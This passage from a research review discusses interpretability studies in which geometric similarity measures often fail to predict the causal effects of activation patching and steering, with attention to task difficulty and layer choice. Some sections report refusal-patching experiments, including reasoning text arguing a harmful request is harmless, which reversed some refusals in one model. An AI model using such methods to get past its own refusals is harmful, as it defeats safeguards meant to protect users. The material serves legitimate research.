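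For each family, Desai and Pendharkar then searched for a small set of MLP neurons at one layer that was enough to sustain the right answer. The sets shared few neurons, with a median Jaccard overlap (the number of neurons in both sets divided by the number in either) of 0.122.

The causal test inserted activations from one family's task into that family's neurons while the model worked on another family's task. For example, while the model worked on a month problem, the researchers set the weekday neurons to zero, which reduced the model's preference for the right month. They then filled those neurons with activations from a weekday problem and measured what share of the lost preference this restored. Over 42 directed pairs of families, that share was 0.651 higher when the two problems asked for the same shift than when they asked for different shifts (95 per cent confidence interval 0.474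 to 0.838).

That result doesn't count in favour of geometry, because Desai and Pendharkar knew the shift from the wording of the task and did not infer it from activations. The geometric predictor was a finer comparison. Each set of neurons moves the model's position on the circle, and the researchers approximated this movement with a formula,

$$T(q) = Aq + b$$

where $q$ is a position in the plane of the circle. Two families had high operator similarity if their formulas gave similar results at 64 test points. Across 161 interventions, operator similarity had a rank correlation of 0.031 with the strength of transfer, after subtracting the average of the controls. It predicted neither which transfers would help nor by how much.

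However, the estimate is imprecise. Operator similarity was a better predictor than neuron overlap by 0.062, with a confidence interval from −0.239 to 0.369. All seven families had already passed the geometry test, so the experiment cannot show whether transfer would fail between tasks that lack a circular layout. Desai and Pendharkar also tried Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct but got only ten usable comparisons, below the preset minimum of 12.

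The three controls were a donor with the wrong shift, a donor from the opposite side of the circle, and a random set of neurons matched for number and activation size. The matched donor's advantage was 0.651 over the wrong-shift donor but only 0.252 over the average of the three controls. If all three averages cover the same interventions, its advantage over the other two controls averaged only about 0.05. A small gap makes sense for the donor from the opposite side of the circle if it still carried the right shift. It would be more troubling for the random neurons, since it would suggest that the selected neurons were not special.

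### Similarity between models

If two separately trained models represent questions with similar geometry, an activation from one should work in the other after some translation. Cárdenas Piepereit (2026), in *Architecture-Dependent Causal Transfer of Activation States Across Large Language Models*, tested this on four small models. Three of them, Qwen2-0.5B, Phi-3-mini and Mistral-7B, are decoder-only models, which process each token using only the tokens before it. The fourth, FLAN-T5, has a separate encoder that reads the text in both directions.

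All the models showed some alignment with one another. Mutual nearest-neighbour alignment, which measures whether items that are close together in one model are also close together in another, ranged from 0.19 to 0.43 among the decoder-only models and from 0.10 to 0.40 between those models and FLAN-T5. Cárdenas Piepereit then trained a small network to translate middle-layer activations from one model into another's activation space. On a set of 20 new questions, a translated activation landed closest to the target model's own activation for the same question 45 to 50 per cent of the time for the three decoder-only pairs, compared with 5 per cent by chance. Translation from Qwen2 into FLAN-T5 did no better than chance, so the causal test excluded FLAN-T5.

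These measures are all geometric, since none alters a running model. For the causal test, Cárdenas Piepereit gave the target model the prompt "Answer:", replaced the activation at the last token with a translated one, and let the model write up to 25 tokens. A trial succeeded if the model's representation of that text was closer to the source question than to any of the other 19. In the control, the translated activation came from a different question.

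| Source and target | Translated activation matches the question | Generated text matches the question | Generated text, control condition |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2-0.5B to Phi-3-mini | 45% | 23.3% | 0% |
| Qwen2-0.5B to Mistral-7B | 50% | 0% | 3.3% |
| Phi-3-mini to Mistral-7B | 45% | 0% | 3.3% |

The geometric scores did not predict which pairs would show a causal effect, and the pair with the best score showed none. But the three scores were almost equal, so they gave little basis for predicting different causal results. Cárdenas Piepereit suggests other possible reasons for the failures with Mistral, including the model's size, its lack of instruction tuning, the choice of layer and the use of reduced numerical precision.

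The one positive result, 7 successes in 30 trials, is also fragile. Its p-value is 0.047 after correction for testing three pairs. The 30 trials were ten questions run three times each, so as few as three questions could account for all seven successes. The generated text also rarely answered the source question. For example, an activation from "What is the square of 9?" led Phi-3-mini to write about the area of a triangle.

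*A Negative Result on Cross-Model Activation Transfer in a Pythia Multi-Hop Setting* (2026) describes a similar failure between two independently trained language models connected by a single linear map, and notes that the failure can occur even when CKA-style similarity is high.

### Readable information with little effect on the output

Researchers can also test whether a model's output depends on information that a probe or direction picks up in its activations. Usama and Chang (2026), in *Convergence Without Understanding*, did this for correctness, meaning whether a model is about to answer a problem correctly. They gave 800 problems in mathematics, science, common sense and truthfulness to 16 models with 1.5 to 72 billion parameters. In the layers before a probe could first detect correctness, the average CKA between models was 0.875.

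They then trained a probe on one model's activations to predict whether that model would be right, and applied it to another model, where its predictions were correct 66 per cent of the time. To test whether the models used this information, they removed the subspace that the probe relied on, which changed only 1.5 per cent of answers.

Both figures are weak evidence for the apparent sharp disagreement. Always guessing the more common outcome would have been correct 62.9 per cent of the time, so the shared signal added only about three percentage points. The 1.5 per cent comes from the only five problems that all 14 models in the main comparison solved. Usama and Chang therefore repeated the test with problems that at least ten of the models had solved, and found an average of 5.5 per cent across eight models, with a range of 3 to 7 per cent.

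Usama and Chang report no ablation of a random subspace of the same size, so 5.5 per cent may be no more than any removal would cause. Switching off individual attention heads changed as many as 63.3 per cent of answers in one model, which shows that the answers could be changed, but they point out that switching off a whole head disrupts much more than information about correctness. The experiment shows that high similarity can coexist with a small causal effect, but it didn't test whether models with more similar representations depended more on the shared subspace, so it doesn't show how closely the two are related.

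Walsh and Barkett (2026), in *Representation Without Control*, report the clearest case of a readable direction that failed to control behaviour. They studied the realization effect, a finding from behavioural economics that people tend to take more risk after a loss that exists only on paper than after one they have settled. In the language model Gemma 3 4B, they averaged the layer 18 activation differences within 756 pairs of prompts, where one prompt in each pair described a settled outcome and the other an open one. The settled prompt scored higher along the resulting direction in 91.1 per cent of another 756 pairs. On prompts that asked for a financial decision, the figure was 80.6 per cent.

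They then steered the model on 648 of these decision prompts. Each asked for a bet of 1 to 1,000 Swiss francs and a risk rating from 1 to 5. The median change in both answers was zero at every strength they tried. The average bet rose slightly whichever way they steered, by 11.80 francs at strength −50 and by 7.24 francs at +50. If the direction controlled betting, one sign should have raised the average bet and the other lowered it.

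The results for risk ratings are less clear. The average change fell steadily from +0.094 at strength −50 to −0.080 at +150, which is consistent with a weak causal effect. But these shifts are less than a tenth of a point, and Walsh and Barkett give no confidence intervals for them. The zero medians don't rule out an effect, because the median change on a five-point scale stays at zero unless about half of the answers move.

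The strength of the signal in unsteered runs was no better as a predictor. An increase of one standard deviation along the direction went with a bet 84 francs higher. After Walsh and Barkett accounted for the subject of the prompt, the amount at stake and similar features, the difference shrank to 5 francs, statistically indistinguishable from zero. Within matched pairs, the correlation between the difference in signal and the difference in bets was 0.072.

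A positive control makes the steering result harder to interpret. Walsh and Barkett had the model classify each scenario as settled or open, the distinction the direction should represent. Steering at +100 raised the share of "settled" answers from 14.0 to only 19.8 per cent, and steering at −100 lowered it to 12.0 per cent. This test used a slightly different version of the direction, and some of its prompts contained the instructions twice. Even so, the intervention may have been too weak to change whether the model represented a scenario as settled or open. In that case, the unchanged bets would not show that the model's bets are independent of this distinction. Walsh and Barkett tried only one layer and one token position, and did not steer with random directions for comparison.

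### Where geometry pointed to the right place

Geometric comparison was more useful in a study of chain-of-thought, the text a model writes to reason before it answers. In *From Concept Alignment to Causal Grounding*, Wang, Wang and colleagues (2026) asked whether a model uses the same internal concepts when it answers directly as when it reasons first. They used sparse autoencoders, auxiliary networks that express an activation as a sum of a few features from a large learned set. Ideally each feature represents one concept, though how reliably they do is a separate question.

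They ran each question both ways in five models, on four datasets, and compared the features active at the answer position. Feature strengths in the two runs were often similar. For Llama-3.1-8B on the logic dataset LogiQA, their cosine similarity averaged 0.91. To measure causal effect, they removed the features active in both runs from the direct run and recorded how much the probability of the answer fell ($\Delta p$). For the same model and dataset, $\Delta p$ averaged 0.145 across layers.

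Alignment on a particular question only weakly predicted the size of $\Delta p$. Wang and colleagues divided the cases at the median of each measure, so half of all cases had a high causal effect. Among cases with high alignment, 54 per cent did, which gives a lift (the ratio of the two) of 1.08. In some early layers the correlation was negative. The measure itself may partly explain why the relationship is weak, because $\Delta p$ can't exceed the answer's original probability and so also depends on how confident the model was.

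However, the comparison did identify features that affected the models' answers. In Qwen3-8B, removing the shared features lowered the probability of the answer by 0.924 on average on the science questions in ARC-Easy. Removing an equal number of random features that were active but not shared lowered it by about 0.18. Removing enough unshared features to change the activation by about as much as removing the shared ones lowered it by 0.14. The contrast was smaller in Llama-3.1-8B, where removing the shared features lowered the probability by 0.371, compared with 0.10 to 0.20 for the controls.

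Some of this success may reflect how active the features are. When Wang and colleagues removed the same number of features from the direct run, chosen only for being the most active, the effect was almost identical (0.935 in Qwen3-8B and 0.366 in Llama-3.1-8B). Features that are strongly active in one run may be more likely to appear in the other.

A study outside the six suggests that geometry can track the size of an effect in comparisons between whole models and tasks. In *Observable Patterns Are Not Explanations*, Aswal, Ferraz and colleagues (2026) examined latent reasoning models, which carry out intermediate steps as activations, or "latent thoughts", without writing them down. They trained four variants of the small model GPT-2 on graph problems and arithmetic word problems, then removed the thoughts and measured the change in accuracy. For one variant, Coconut, accuracy barely changed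 on the graph problems (98.0 to 97.8 per cent) but fell sharply on arithmetic (35.7 to 7.7 per cent).

The geometry of Coconut's thoughts also differed between the two tasks. On the graph problems, each thought was almost a copy of the one before. On arithmetic, the thoughts changed from step to step, and a fitted model could partly predict the changes. Of the eight combinations of variant and task, the three in which removing the thoughts changed accuracy by 0.2 percentage points or less had nearly static thoughts, while the three with the largest changes in accuracy had thoughts that evolved. In one of the latter three, removing the thoughts improved accuracy from 30.8 to 39.1 per cent, so the geometry followed the size of the effect but not its sign. Eight combinations are too few to establish a rule, and the two tasks differ in many other ways.

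Aswal and colleagues also included variants without the mechanisms that earlier researchers had credited with producing readable patterns. One such pattern in Coconut resembled a systematic search through a graph, with probability concentrating on the nodes that led to the target. This pattern also appeared in a variant that was trained on the same schedule but could not feed its thoughts back into itself.

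### How far the pattern extends

| Study | What geometry predicted | Controls in the causal test |
|---|---|---|
| *How Far Can You Steer?* | The sign, modestly; not the size | Equal steering strength, permuted behaviour labels |
| Desai and Pendharkar | Neither sign nor size | Wrong shift, opposite side of the circle, random neurons |
| Cárdenas Piepereit | Neither the presence of an effect nor its size | Activation from a different question |
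| Usama and Chang | No large effect despite high similarity; relation to size not tested | No random subspace; whole attention heads removed for comparison |
| Wang and colleagues | Which features mattered; hardly the size | Random features matched by number or by size of change |
| Walsh and Barkett | Neither sign nor size for bets | Opposite steering sign, classification task |

Geometry was better at answering coarse questions, such as which features matter at all, than at ranking effects by size. This may be because a similarity score doesn't measure how strongly later layers respond.

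The weak correlations may understate how informative geometric measures are, because geometry varied little in several experiments. Desai and Pendharkar compared only tasks that had passed the test for circular structure, and Cárdenas Piepereit's three pairs had almost the same score. A measure that can't rank such similar cases might still distinguish them from cases with no shared structure. The published literature may also overstate disagreement if researchers are more likely to report a striking failure of geometry than an unremarkable agreement.

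The interventions used models with at most 14 billion parameters. Usama and Chang calculated CKA for two models of about 70 billion parameters, but the models in their wider ablation test had no more than 7 billion. None of the six studies tested the much larger models that leading companies deploy, so the relationship could be stronger or weaker in those models.

The tasks also had answers that were easy to score, such as multiple-choice options, positions in a cycle and bets given as a single number, so the results may not carry over to ordinary writing. When *How Far Can You Steer?* tested free text, steering still raised and lowered sycophancy as intended, but steering in either direction raised the average hallucination score, from 1.86 to about 2.08 on a scale from 0 to 4. A cosine that predicts the sign of an effect on multiple-choice answers may fail to predict it in free text.

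## Could the disagreement come from how well the model does the task?

Ability, meaning how well a model does a task before any intervention, accounts for some of the disagreement between geometric and causal measures. It limits how far an intervention can move the output and affects the directions that researchers extract from activations. When a study combines tasks that a model can do with tasks that it can't, the differences in ability can create a strong correlation between geometry and causal effect, or hide a real one. But ability doesn't explain all of the disagreement, because every family of tasks in Desai and Pendharkar's transfer experiment had passed an accuracy test, and geometric similarity still did not predict transfer between them.

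### Floors and ceilings

An ablation can only remove an ability that the model has. If a model gets every question in a task wrong, removing any component will either leave its accuracy unchanged or raise it. If the model gets every question right, steering can't improve its score. Ablation can still lower that score, but not if the model only becomes less confident and its first choice stays the same.

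Huang (2026), in *When Do Attention-Head Ablations Support Causal Claims?*, found both problems in GPT-2 small (124 million parameters). The model got none of 200 addition problems right. It was right 99.5 per cent of the time on a copying task, in which it saw four words, then the first three again, and had to supply the fourth. Huang also recorded the log-probability of the right answer, which averaged −7.44 for addition and −0.83 for copying. Unlike accuracy, this score could still fall in both tasks.

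After correcting faulty ablation code, Huang chose the five attention heads that mattered most on half of the copying examples and tested them on the other half. Removing one of these heads lowered the log-probability of the right word by 0.41 on average, compared with 0.03 for a randomly chosen head. A drop of 0.41 multiplies the word's probability by about 0.66, so it will often still be the model's top prediction.

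But a task the model fails is still a poor test, even with a graded score. A log-probability of −7.44 corresponds to a probability of about 0.06 per cent, and changes at that level may have little to do with addition. Huang used addition as a control task, to check whether the five heads mattered more for copying than for other tasks. The difference was 0.139 in the first run (p = 0.078) and 0.056 in a larger one (p = 0.274). That result is hard to interpret when the model can't do addition at all.

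### Difficulty in the direction itself

Ability can also distort geometric measurements. A direction computed by subtracting one group's average activation from another's captures everything that differs between the two groups of prompts, including their difficulty. Aamir and Bin Adil (2026), in *A Capitulation Direction Emerges With Scale*, looked for a direction for capitulation, in which a model abandons a correct answer because the user objects. If a model capitulates mostly on hard questions, the difference between capitulating and holding firm will partly reflect question difficulty.

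To avoid this, they used only questions on which the same model sometimes gave way and sometimes held firm, depending on how the user objected. They took the difference between the two kinds of case within each question, then averaged across questions. They tested the result on held-out questions using AUROC, the probability that a random case of giving way scores higher than a random case of holding firm, where chance is 0.5. Among eight models with 0.5 to 14 billion parameters, only the three with at least 7 billion reached the preset threshold of 0.70.

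The models' ability at the task also mattered in the causal test, because removing the direction changed some of their first answers, before any objection. Aamir and Bin Adil therefore compared only questions that the model answered correctly both with and without the ablation. In Qwen2.5-7B, where the direction was strongest, ablation lowered the rate of switching to a wrong answer by 4.8 percentage points (95 per cent confidence interval 1.2 to 8.3). Removing weaker directions from two other models had no clear effect. Aamir and Bin Adil conclude that a direction's quality predicts its causal relevance, but they tested only three models, and the confidence intervals overlap.

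### Pooling easy and hard tasks

Suppose a researcher measures the cosine and the causal transfer between the two directions in each of six pairs, three from an easy task and three from a hard one.

| Task | (Cosine, transfer) for each pair | Correlation |
|---|---|---|
| Easy | (0.80, 0.85), (0.85, 0.95), (0.90, 0.85) | 0 |
| Hard | (0.40, 0.10), (0.45, 0.20), (0.50, 0.10) | 0 |
| Both | All six pairs | 0.97 |

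In each task, transfer rises from the first pair to the second and then falls back by the same amount, so the correlation is exactly 0. The pooled figure of 0.97 comes entirely from the difference between the tasks. In general, the covariance of cosine $c$ and transfer $t$ splits into a part within tasks and a part between them:

$$\mathrm{Cov}(c,t) = \mathbb{E}\big[\mathrm{Cov}(c,t \mid \text{task})\big] + \mathrm{Cov}\big(\mathbb{E}[c \mid \text{task}],\, \mathbb{E}[t \mid \text{task}]\big)$$

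Here the first part is 0. The second is 0.075 because the easy task has both a higher average cosine (0.85 vs. 0.45) and a higher average transfer score (0.88 vs. 0.13). If we swapped the two tasks' cosines and kept their transfer scores the same, the pooled correlation would be −0.97.

Pooling the tasks can also hide a relationship. Suppose the easy task gives (0.80, 0.80), (0.85, 0.85) and (0.90, 0.90), and the hard task gives (0.80, 0.05), (0.85, 0.10) and (0.90, 0.15). The correlation is 1 within each task but only 0.11 across all six points, because nearly all the variation in transfer comes from difficulty.

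These are cases of Simpson's paradox. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Simpson's Paradox* (2021) defines it as an association that emerges, disappears or reverses when a population is divided into subpopulations. It is common outside AI. *What Do Digital Traces Predict?* (2026) is a study of how students reason about online sources. Predictions based on the pages students consulted had a correlation of 0.415 with one rating when all tasks were pooled, and 0.015 within tasks. Standardising the ratings separately for each task reduced the typical gap between pooled and within-task correlations to 0.008.

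Pooling also makes some evidence in favour of geometry hard to interpret. *Steering Geometry* (2026) scores steering vectors on geometric fidelity, which is how well they reproduce the structure of human values. Across seven steering methods in two models (14 data points), fidelity had a rank correlation of 0.84 with a measure of how steering towards one value affects others. Each method's accuracy gain on its target value predicted the same measure almost as well (0.78), so both correlations may simply reflect that some methods work better than others. Fidelity had a bigger advantage over accuracy gain on a second measure, which ignores the strength of the effects. This is some evidence against that explanation, but 14 points are too few to separate the two influences with confidence.

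### Function vectors

The best-documented case of a model's task ability distorting a comparison involves function vectors. *Steerable but Not Decodable* (Nadaf, 2026) computes a function vector as the difference between a model's average activations on prompts with and without worked examples of a task. Steering with this vector should make the model do the task without examples.

In an earlier study, Nadaf tested three tasks: giving a word's opposite, capitalising it and reversing a text's sentiment. Each task had eight prompt templates, such as "The opposite of hot is cold" and "antonym(hot) = cold". Nadaf extracted a vector from one template, applied it to another and measured accuracy. With 16 layers, this gave 2,688 pairs of templates per model. In the base version of Llama-3.1-8B, the cosine between two templates' vectors correlated negatively with transfer accuracy (−0.572), so more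 similar vectors appeared to transfer worse.

| Task | Accuracy on the vector's own template | Correlation of cosine and transfer |
|---|---|---|
| Opposites | 0.573 | −0.152 |
| Capitalising | 0.000 | −0.099 |
| Reversing sentiment | 0.021 | 0.253 |
| All three pooled | | −0.572 |

In two of the three tasks, the vectors had almost no effect even on the templates they came from. These vectors were similar to one another, so they added many pairs with high cosine and no transfer, while the working vectors for opposites had lower cosines. When Nadaf analyzed each task and layer separately, only one of the 48 correlations was significantly negative, nine were significantly positive, and the rest were not significant.

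The failed tasks also inflated the count of apparent disagreements. Nadaf found 438 pairs with a cosine above 0.80 but a transfer accuracy below 0.40, and 428 of them came from two tasks, capitalising and reversing sentiment. A vector that doesn't work anywhere is no evidence that similar vectors fail to transfer. Activation patching was also impossible for these two tasks because there were no successful runs to copy activations from.

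Nadaf suggests that the failed vectors were similar because they contained mostly prompt formatting, which varies less between templates than task content does. But failure does not always raise the cosine. In *On the Generalization of Steering Vectors for Chain-of-Thought Faithfulness* (2026), vectors from different cues shared a direction only in the model where steering changed behaviour. In that model, three of the four vectors had cosines of 0.49 to 0.82 with one another. Failed vectors can therefore bias a pooled correlation in either direction.

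The larger study covered 12 tasks and six models, the base and instruction-tuned versions of Llama-3.1-8B, Gemma-2-9B and Mistral-7B. No two tasks shared a template. Eight templates make 56 ordered pairs per task, or 4,032 across all tasks and models. The pooled correlation between cosine and transfer now ranged from −0.20 to 0.13. Nadaf then predicted transfer from the average for each task, with and without the cosine:

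$$t = \beta_0 + \beta_1\,\bar t_{\text{task}} + \beta_2\,c$$

The task average alone explained between 40.2 and 58.5 per cent of the variance, depending on the model. Adding the cosine raised this by at most 1.1 percentage points.

This is strong evidence against a single relationship across tasks, but weaker evidence against relationships within individual tasks. The regression fits one slope for cosine across all tasks, so positive and negative slopes in different tasks can cancel out. In the instruction-tuned Mistral model, the correlation for naming an object's colour was 0.589, so cosine accounted for about 35 per cent of the variance in that task. In the Llama base model, the correlation for naming a word's category was −0.510. Nadaf attributes the Llama figure to a floor effect, since those vectors had an accuracy of only 0.085. But the same task gave −0.461 in the Mistral base model,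 where accuracy was 0.315, so a floor effect is a less convincing explanation there. Each correlation also combines pairs from many layers, and function vectors work better at some layers than at others.

Accuracy predicted steering results much better than cosine did. Across tasks, a model's accuracy without examples or steering correlated at 0.72 to 0.87 with its accuracy under steering. A vector's accuracy on its own template correlated at 0.80 to 0.93 with its accuracy on other templates, and Nadaf concludes that most failures of transfer begin with a weak vector. But that second correlation is also pooled across tasks, so it may arise partly because some tasks are easier than others.

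### A geometric score that marked failed runs

A model's ability at the task can mislead researchers about geometric scores computed from gradients as well as those computed from activations. Some developers of models that both interpret and generate images try to reduce conflict between the two tasks' gradients, assuming this helps the model do both well. In *Does Gradient Conflict Predict the Understanding–Generation Trade-Off?*, Jiang, Luo and colleagues (2026) tested this assumption by training small transformers in 63 configurations. Each model learned to generate coloured grids from descriptions and to answer questions about grids, and its overall score was its average accuracy on the two tasks.

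No overall measure of gradient direction taken early in training had a correlation stronger than about −0.2 with the final score, and every confidence interval included zero. A high ratio between the two gradients' lengths mostly marked runs that had failed to learn one of the tasks. Across 252 checkpoints, the ratio's correlation was −0.65 with the score at the same checkpoint and −0.80 with accuracy at generating grids. Among configurations that had mastered generation, its correlation with the overall score was 0.02 (95 per cent confidence interval −0.17 to 0.18).

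The failed runs also obscured the relationship between self-consistency and the overall score. Self-consistency is the share of questions a model answers correctly about its own grids. Its correlation with the overall score was 0.854 among runs that had mastered generation, but −0.117 across all checkpoints. Models trained with one method never learned to generate grids. They drew uniform backgrounds and answered questions about them correctly, so they had high self-consistency but the worst overall scores.

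Removing the failed runs could have weakened the ratio's correlation simply by leaving less variation, but other measures remained correlated with the score after the same restriction. For example, the correlation for effective rank, which measures how many directions the activations spread over, was 0.70 across all checkpoints and 0.47 among the successful runs. Effective rank is also a geometric measure, so the ratio's weaker correlation is not evidence against geometric measures in general. The models had only 3.2 million parameters, and 63 configurations were enough to reliably detect only correlations of about 0.36 or more.

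### Checking a second outcome

An erratic causal result can mean that the intervention failed or that the score had no room to change. Reblitz-Richardson separated these explanations by checking a second outcome that the same intervention should change. Patching between requests with opposite moral judgements shifted the refusal score consistently in OLMo-3, by −0.083 on average. In Llama-3.1-8B, the shift varied in sign from pair to pair, with a median of 0.029 and a standard deviation of 0.31. But the same patch shifted Llama's moral-judgement score consistently, with a confidence interval that excluded zero.

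The patch was therefore working. Llama already refused 83 to 100 per cent of the harmful requests before patching, and Reblitz-Richardson concludes that its refusal score was saturated. The shifts also became more erratic for more severe requests, which fits that explanation.

The planned comparison was a ratio with the refusal effect in its denominator, and its confidence interval ran from −2.3 to 4.9. Reblitz-Richardson calculated from saved results that no feasible number of extra pairs would narrow the interval enough. The better option was to patch in the opposite direction, removing harmful content from requests that the model refused, so that the score had room to fall.

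A ceiling can also make a model seem to respond in only one direction. When Reblitz-Richardson began GPT-OSS-20B's reasoning with text arguing that a request was harmful, the model refused all seven harmless requests. Text arguing that a request was harmless reversed none of seven refusals of harmful requests. But those refusals had started at the ceiling, and zero out of seven is compatible with a true rate of up to about 43 per cent. In a later test with increasingly strong arguments, the strongest reversed six out of ten refusals, and five out of ten in a replication.

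A second outcome can confirm that an intervention works, but it can't prove why the first outcome was erratic. For example, the two may depend on different parts of the model. The Llama case also comes from a single research program, so it is unclear how often saturation explains such results elsewhere.

### Controls and their limits

The simplest control is an accuracy gate, which excludes tasks below a minimum accuracy. The minimum is somewhat arbitrary. Nadaf recommended 0.50 after the first study but used 0.10 in the second. In the Llama base model, nine of the 12 tasks pass at 0.10 and five at 0.50. The average within-task correlation between cosine and transfer is 0.06 with the lower minimum and 0.07 with the higher one, so the choice hardly matters in this case. Without a gate, the average is 0.007.

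If the minimum accuracy for including a task is low, weak task performance can still be mistaken for failed transfer. Three of the nine tasks that pass a minimum of 0.10 have an accuracy of only 0.357 on the vector's own template. Their average transfer accuracy is close to that, between 0.316 and 0.365, but a cut-off of 0.40 would count most of their high-cosine pairs as failures. Dividing transfer accuracy by the accuracy of the target template's own vector avoids this, if that vector works well enough for the ratio to be stable.

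Gates on individual questions introduce a different bias. *Correctness Conditioning as Selection in Chain-of-Thought Faithfulness Evaluation* (2026) examines tests of whether a model's answer follows changes to its written reasoning. Let $\pi(D)$ be the model's accuracy at difficulty $D$ and $\eta(D)$ the rate at which its answer follows the change. If correctness and following are otherwise unrelated, keeping only correct answers changes the estimate by

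$$\Delta = \frac{\mathrm{Cov}\big(\eta(D), \pi(D)\big)}{P(\text{correct})}$$

Suppose half of the questions are easy, with an accuracy of 0.9 and a following rate of 0.8, and half are hard, with an accuracy of 0.3 and a following rate of 0.2. The average following rate is 0.5 across all questions but 0.65 across those answered correctly, because three-quarters of the correct answers are to easy questions. In the paper's data, differences in difficulty accounted for 21.9 to 42.8 per cent of the gap. The same selection applies to Aamir and Bin Adil, whose ablation result comes from questions that the model answers correctly both with and without the intervention, so it may not hold for harder ones.

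A gate also restricts the range of the data, which weakens correlations. If the true correlation between cosine and transfer is 0.60 and the gate halves the standard deviation of the cosine without changing the slope of the regression line or the scatter around the line, the correlation falls to 0.35.

Within-task analysis doesn't need a threshold, but it needs enough pairs in each task and can't explain why one task transfers better than another. Regression on baseline accuracy keeps the comparison between tasks. It asks whether the cosine still predicts transfer among cases with the same ability $a$, which the partial correlation summarises:

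$$r_{ct \cdot a} = \frac{r_{ct} - r_{ca}\,r_{ta}}{\sqrt{(1 - r_{ca}^2)(1 - r_{ta}^2)}}$$

In the six-pair example, with $a$ set to 1 for the easy task and 0 for the hard one, $r_{ca}$ is 0.980 and $r_{ta}$ is 0.992. Their product is 0.972, the same as $r_{ct}$, so the partial correlation is 0.

*How to train your model organism* (2026) applies this kind of control to models trained to follow a hidden rule. AI agents recovered the rule more often from more capable models, which suggested that more capable models were easier to interpret. But the same pattern appeared for an agent that saw only ten inputs and the model's yes-or-no answers, all consistent with the rule. Simple rules were easier to recover, and training a model to follow them did less damage to its general capability. Controlling for the rule's difficulty moved every correlation between capability and the agents' success towards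 zero.

Such a regression removes only the part of ability that the researcher measured. Nadaf used 50 prompts per template, and an accuracy of 0.5 estimated from 50 prompts has a standard error of 0.07. Some of the real difference in ability will therefore remain and may look like an effect of geometry.

Graded scores reduce floor and ceiling effects, but they don't always remove them. Llama's refusal score was already continuous and still had no room to change. Whether an ablation has the same effect on two tasks also depends on whether the researcher compares log-probabilities or probabilities. A fall of 0.41 in log-probability lowers a probability of 0.44 by about 0.15, but a probability of 0.0006 by only 0.0002.

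Ability may also be an effect of the representation. If a model uses one direction for opposites in English and French, that may explain both why it does the French task well and why the English direction transfers. Adjusting for French accuracy would then remove part of the effect that the researcher wants to measure. The six pairs in the worked example fit this account too. The hard task may be hard because its directions are poorly aligned. In that case, the pooled correlation of 0.97 reflects a real influence of geometry, and the correlations within tasks are zero because the cosines within each task differ only slightly.

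Adjusting the same data cannot decide between these accounts, but an experiment that changes the geometry directly can help. Jiang and colleagues did this by removing 25 to 100 per cent of the part of one task's gradient that lay along the other's. If conflict had been reducing the models' ability, removing it should have improved their final scores. But the average score varied by only 0.005 across all levels of removal, while the standard deviation between runs at the same level was 0.028.

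## Could it come from the layer at which each measure was taken?

Some of the disagreement does come from the choice of layer. Information can be easy to read at one layer but affect the output only at another, so a geometric score from one layer and a causal score from another can disagree even when both are correct. In one comparison of two models, moving the measurement by four layers shrank an apparent difference by three-quarters. But depth doesn't explain every disagreement. *How Far Can You Steer?* calculated its correlations separately at each depth, and cosine was still almost unrelated to the size of transfer.

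### When a patch comes too late

Take the prompt "Le contraire de grand est" again. Suppose that the activation at "grand" holds the word's meaning by layer 5, that attention copies this meaning to the last token at layer 12, and that the last token's activation settles on "petit" by layer 20. Patching the activation at "grand" in layer 8 would then change the answer, but patching it in layer 15 would not, because attention has already copied the meaning to the last token. The activation at "grand" may still contain the word's meaning at layer 15, so a geometric measure could give a high score there even though an intervention has no effect.

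Patching the last token's whole activation at layer 25 has the opposite problem. It would change the answer, but only by copying the donor's finished answer, so the change would show little about how the model reached that answer.

The commitment depth is the layer beyond which changing the information behind a decision no longer changes the decision. It depends on the task and on the intervention, since a patch at one token may stop affecting the decision several layers before a patch at another.

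### A difference that shrank at layer 12

Reblitz-Richardson patched activations in both directions to test whether adding harmful content to a request affects refusal more than removing it does, and calculated an asymmetry score that is positive when adding it has the larger effect. At layer 16, Llama-3.1-8B appeared much easier to push towards refusal than away from it, unlike OLMo-3-7B-Instruct.

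| Layer | Llama-3.1-8B | OLMo-3-7B-Instruct | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| 16 | 0.82 | −0.20 | 1.03 |
| 12 | −0.28 | −0.54 | 0.26 |

A sweep over layers suggested another explanation. Removing harmful content lowered Llama's refusal score at layers 8, 12 and 14 (by 0.12, 0.11 and 0.20), and all three confidence intervals excluded zero. At layer 16 the change was only −0.014. In OLMo, the same intervention still had a clear effect at layer 16 (−0.62). Whether the model would refuse was therefore settled between layers 14 and 16 in Llama, and at layer 16 or later in OLMo. At layer 12, before refusal was settled in either model, the difference fell to 0.26.

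The two differences alone don't prove that depth was responsible. The first has a 95 per cent confidence interval of 0.16 to 1.61, which includes 0.26, and Reblitz-Richardson gives no interval for the second. The sweep is stronger evidence because the effect of removing harmful content disappeared in one model and not in the other. The size of the effect is less certain, since at layer 12 in Llama the sweep gave −0.11 and a fuller run gave −0.57.

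Another difference between the models remained when the depth was matched. At layer 12, patching only the directions that carry moral content recovered 85 per cent of the full effect on refusal in Llama but 43 per cent in OLMo.

This example compares two causal results, but a similar mismatch can arise between a geometric result and a causal one. Usama and Chang found high CKA in the layers before a probe could detect correctness, but their ablation removed what the probe had detected, so it apparently acted on later layers. The high similarity and the small causal effect may therefore come from different stages of the computation.

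### Steering early and reading late

The gap in depth is much larger for function vectors. Nadaf compared steering with the logit lens, which converts an activation from an earlier layer into logits the same way the model converts its final activation. This shows which token the model would predict if it stopped at that layer. Like a probe, the lens measures what can be read from activations, but it needs no training.

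Nadaf counted an answer as readable at a layer if its first token was among the lens's top ten for at least 10 per cent of examples. In Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, which has 32 layers, the best layer for steering the past-tense task averaged 13.8, and answers first became readable at layer 24. For naming a country's capital, the figures were 5.2 and 30. The gap between the layers makes sense if the vector sets the task and the later layers work out the answer.

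A gap of this kind is harmless if the researcher searches every layer with both measures. Nadaf did so for 12 tasks in six models, or 72 cases in all. In 58, steering worked and the lens could read the answer at some layer. In three, the lens could read the answer but steering failed, and in one, neither worked. In the remaining 10, steering worked although the lens could not read the answer at any layer. For example, steering the base version of Llama towards capitals reached an accuracy of 0.880 at layer 4, but the lens never exceeded 0.056.

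Choosing a different layer can't resolve these 10 cases, but a better decoder might. Earlier layers may hold the answer in a form that the model's final step can't convert. A tuned lens corrects for this by learning, for each layer, a transformation that makes its activations resemble those of the last layer. Nadaf used a restricted version:

$$T_\ell(h) = (1 + \delta_\ell) \odot h + b_\ell$$

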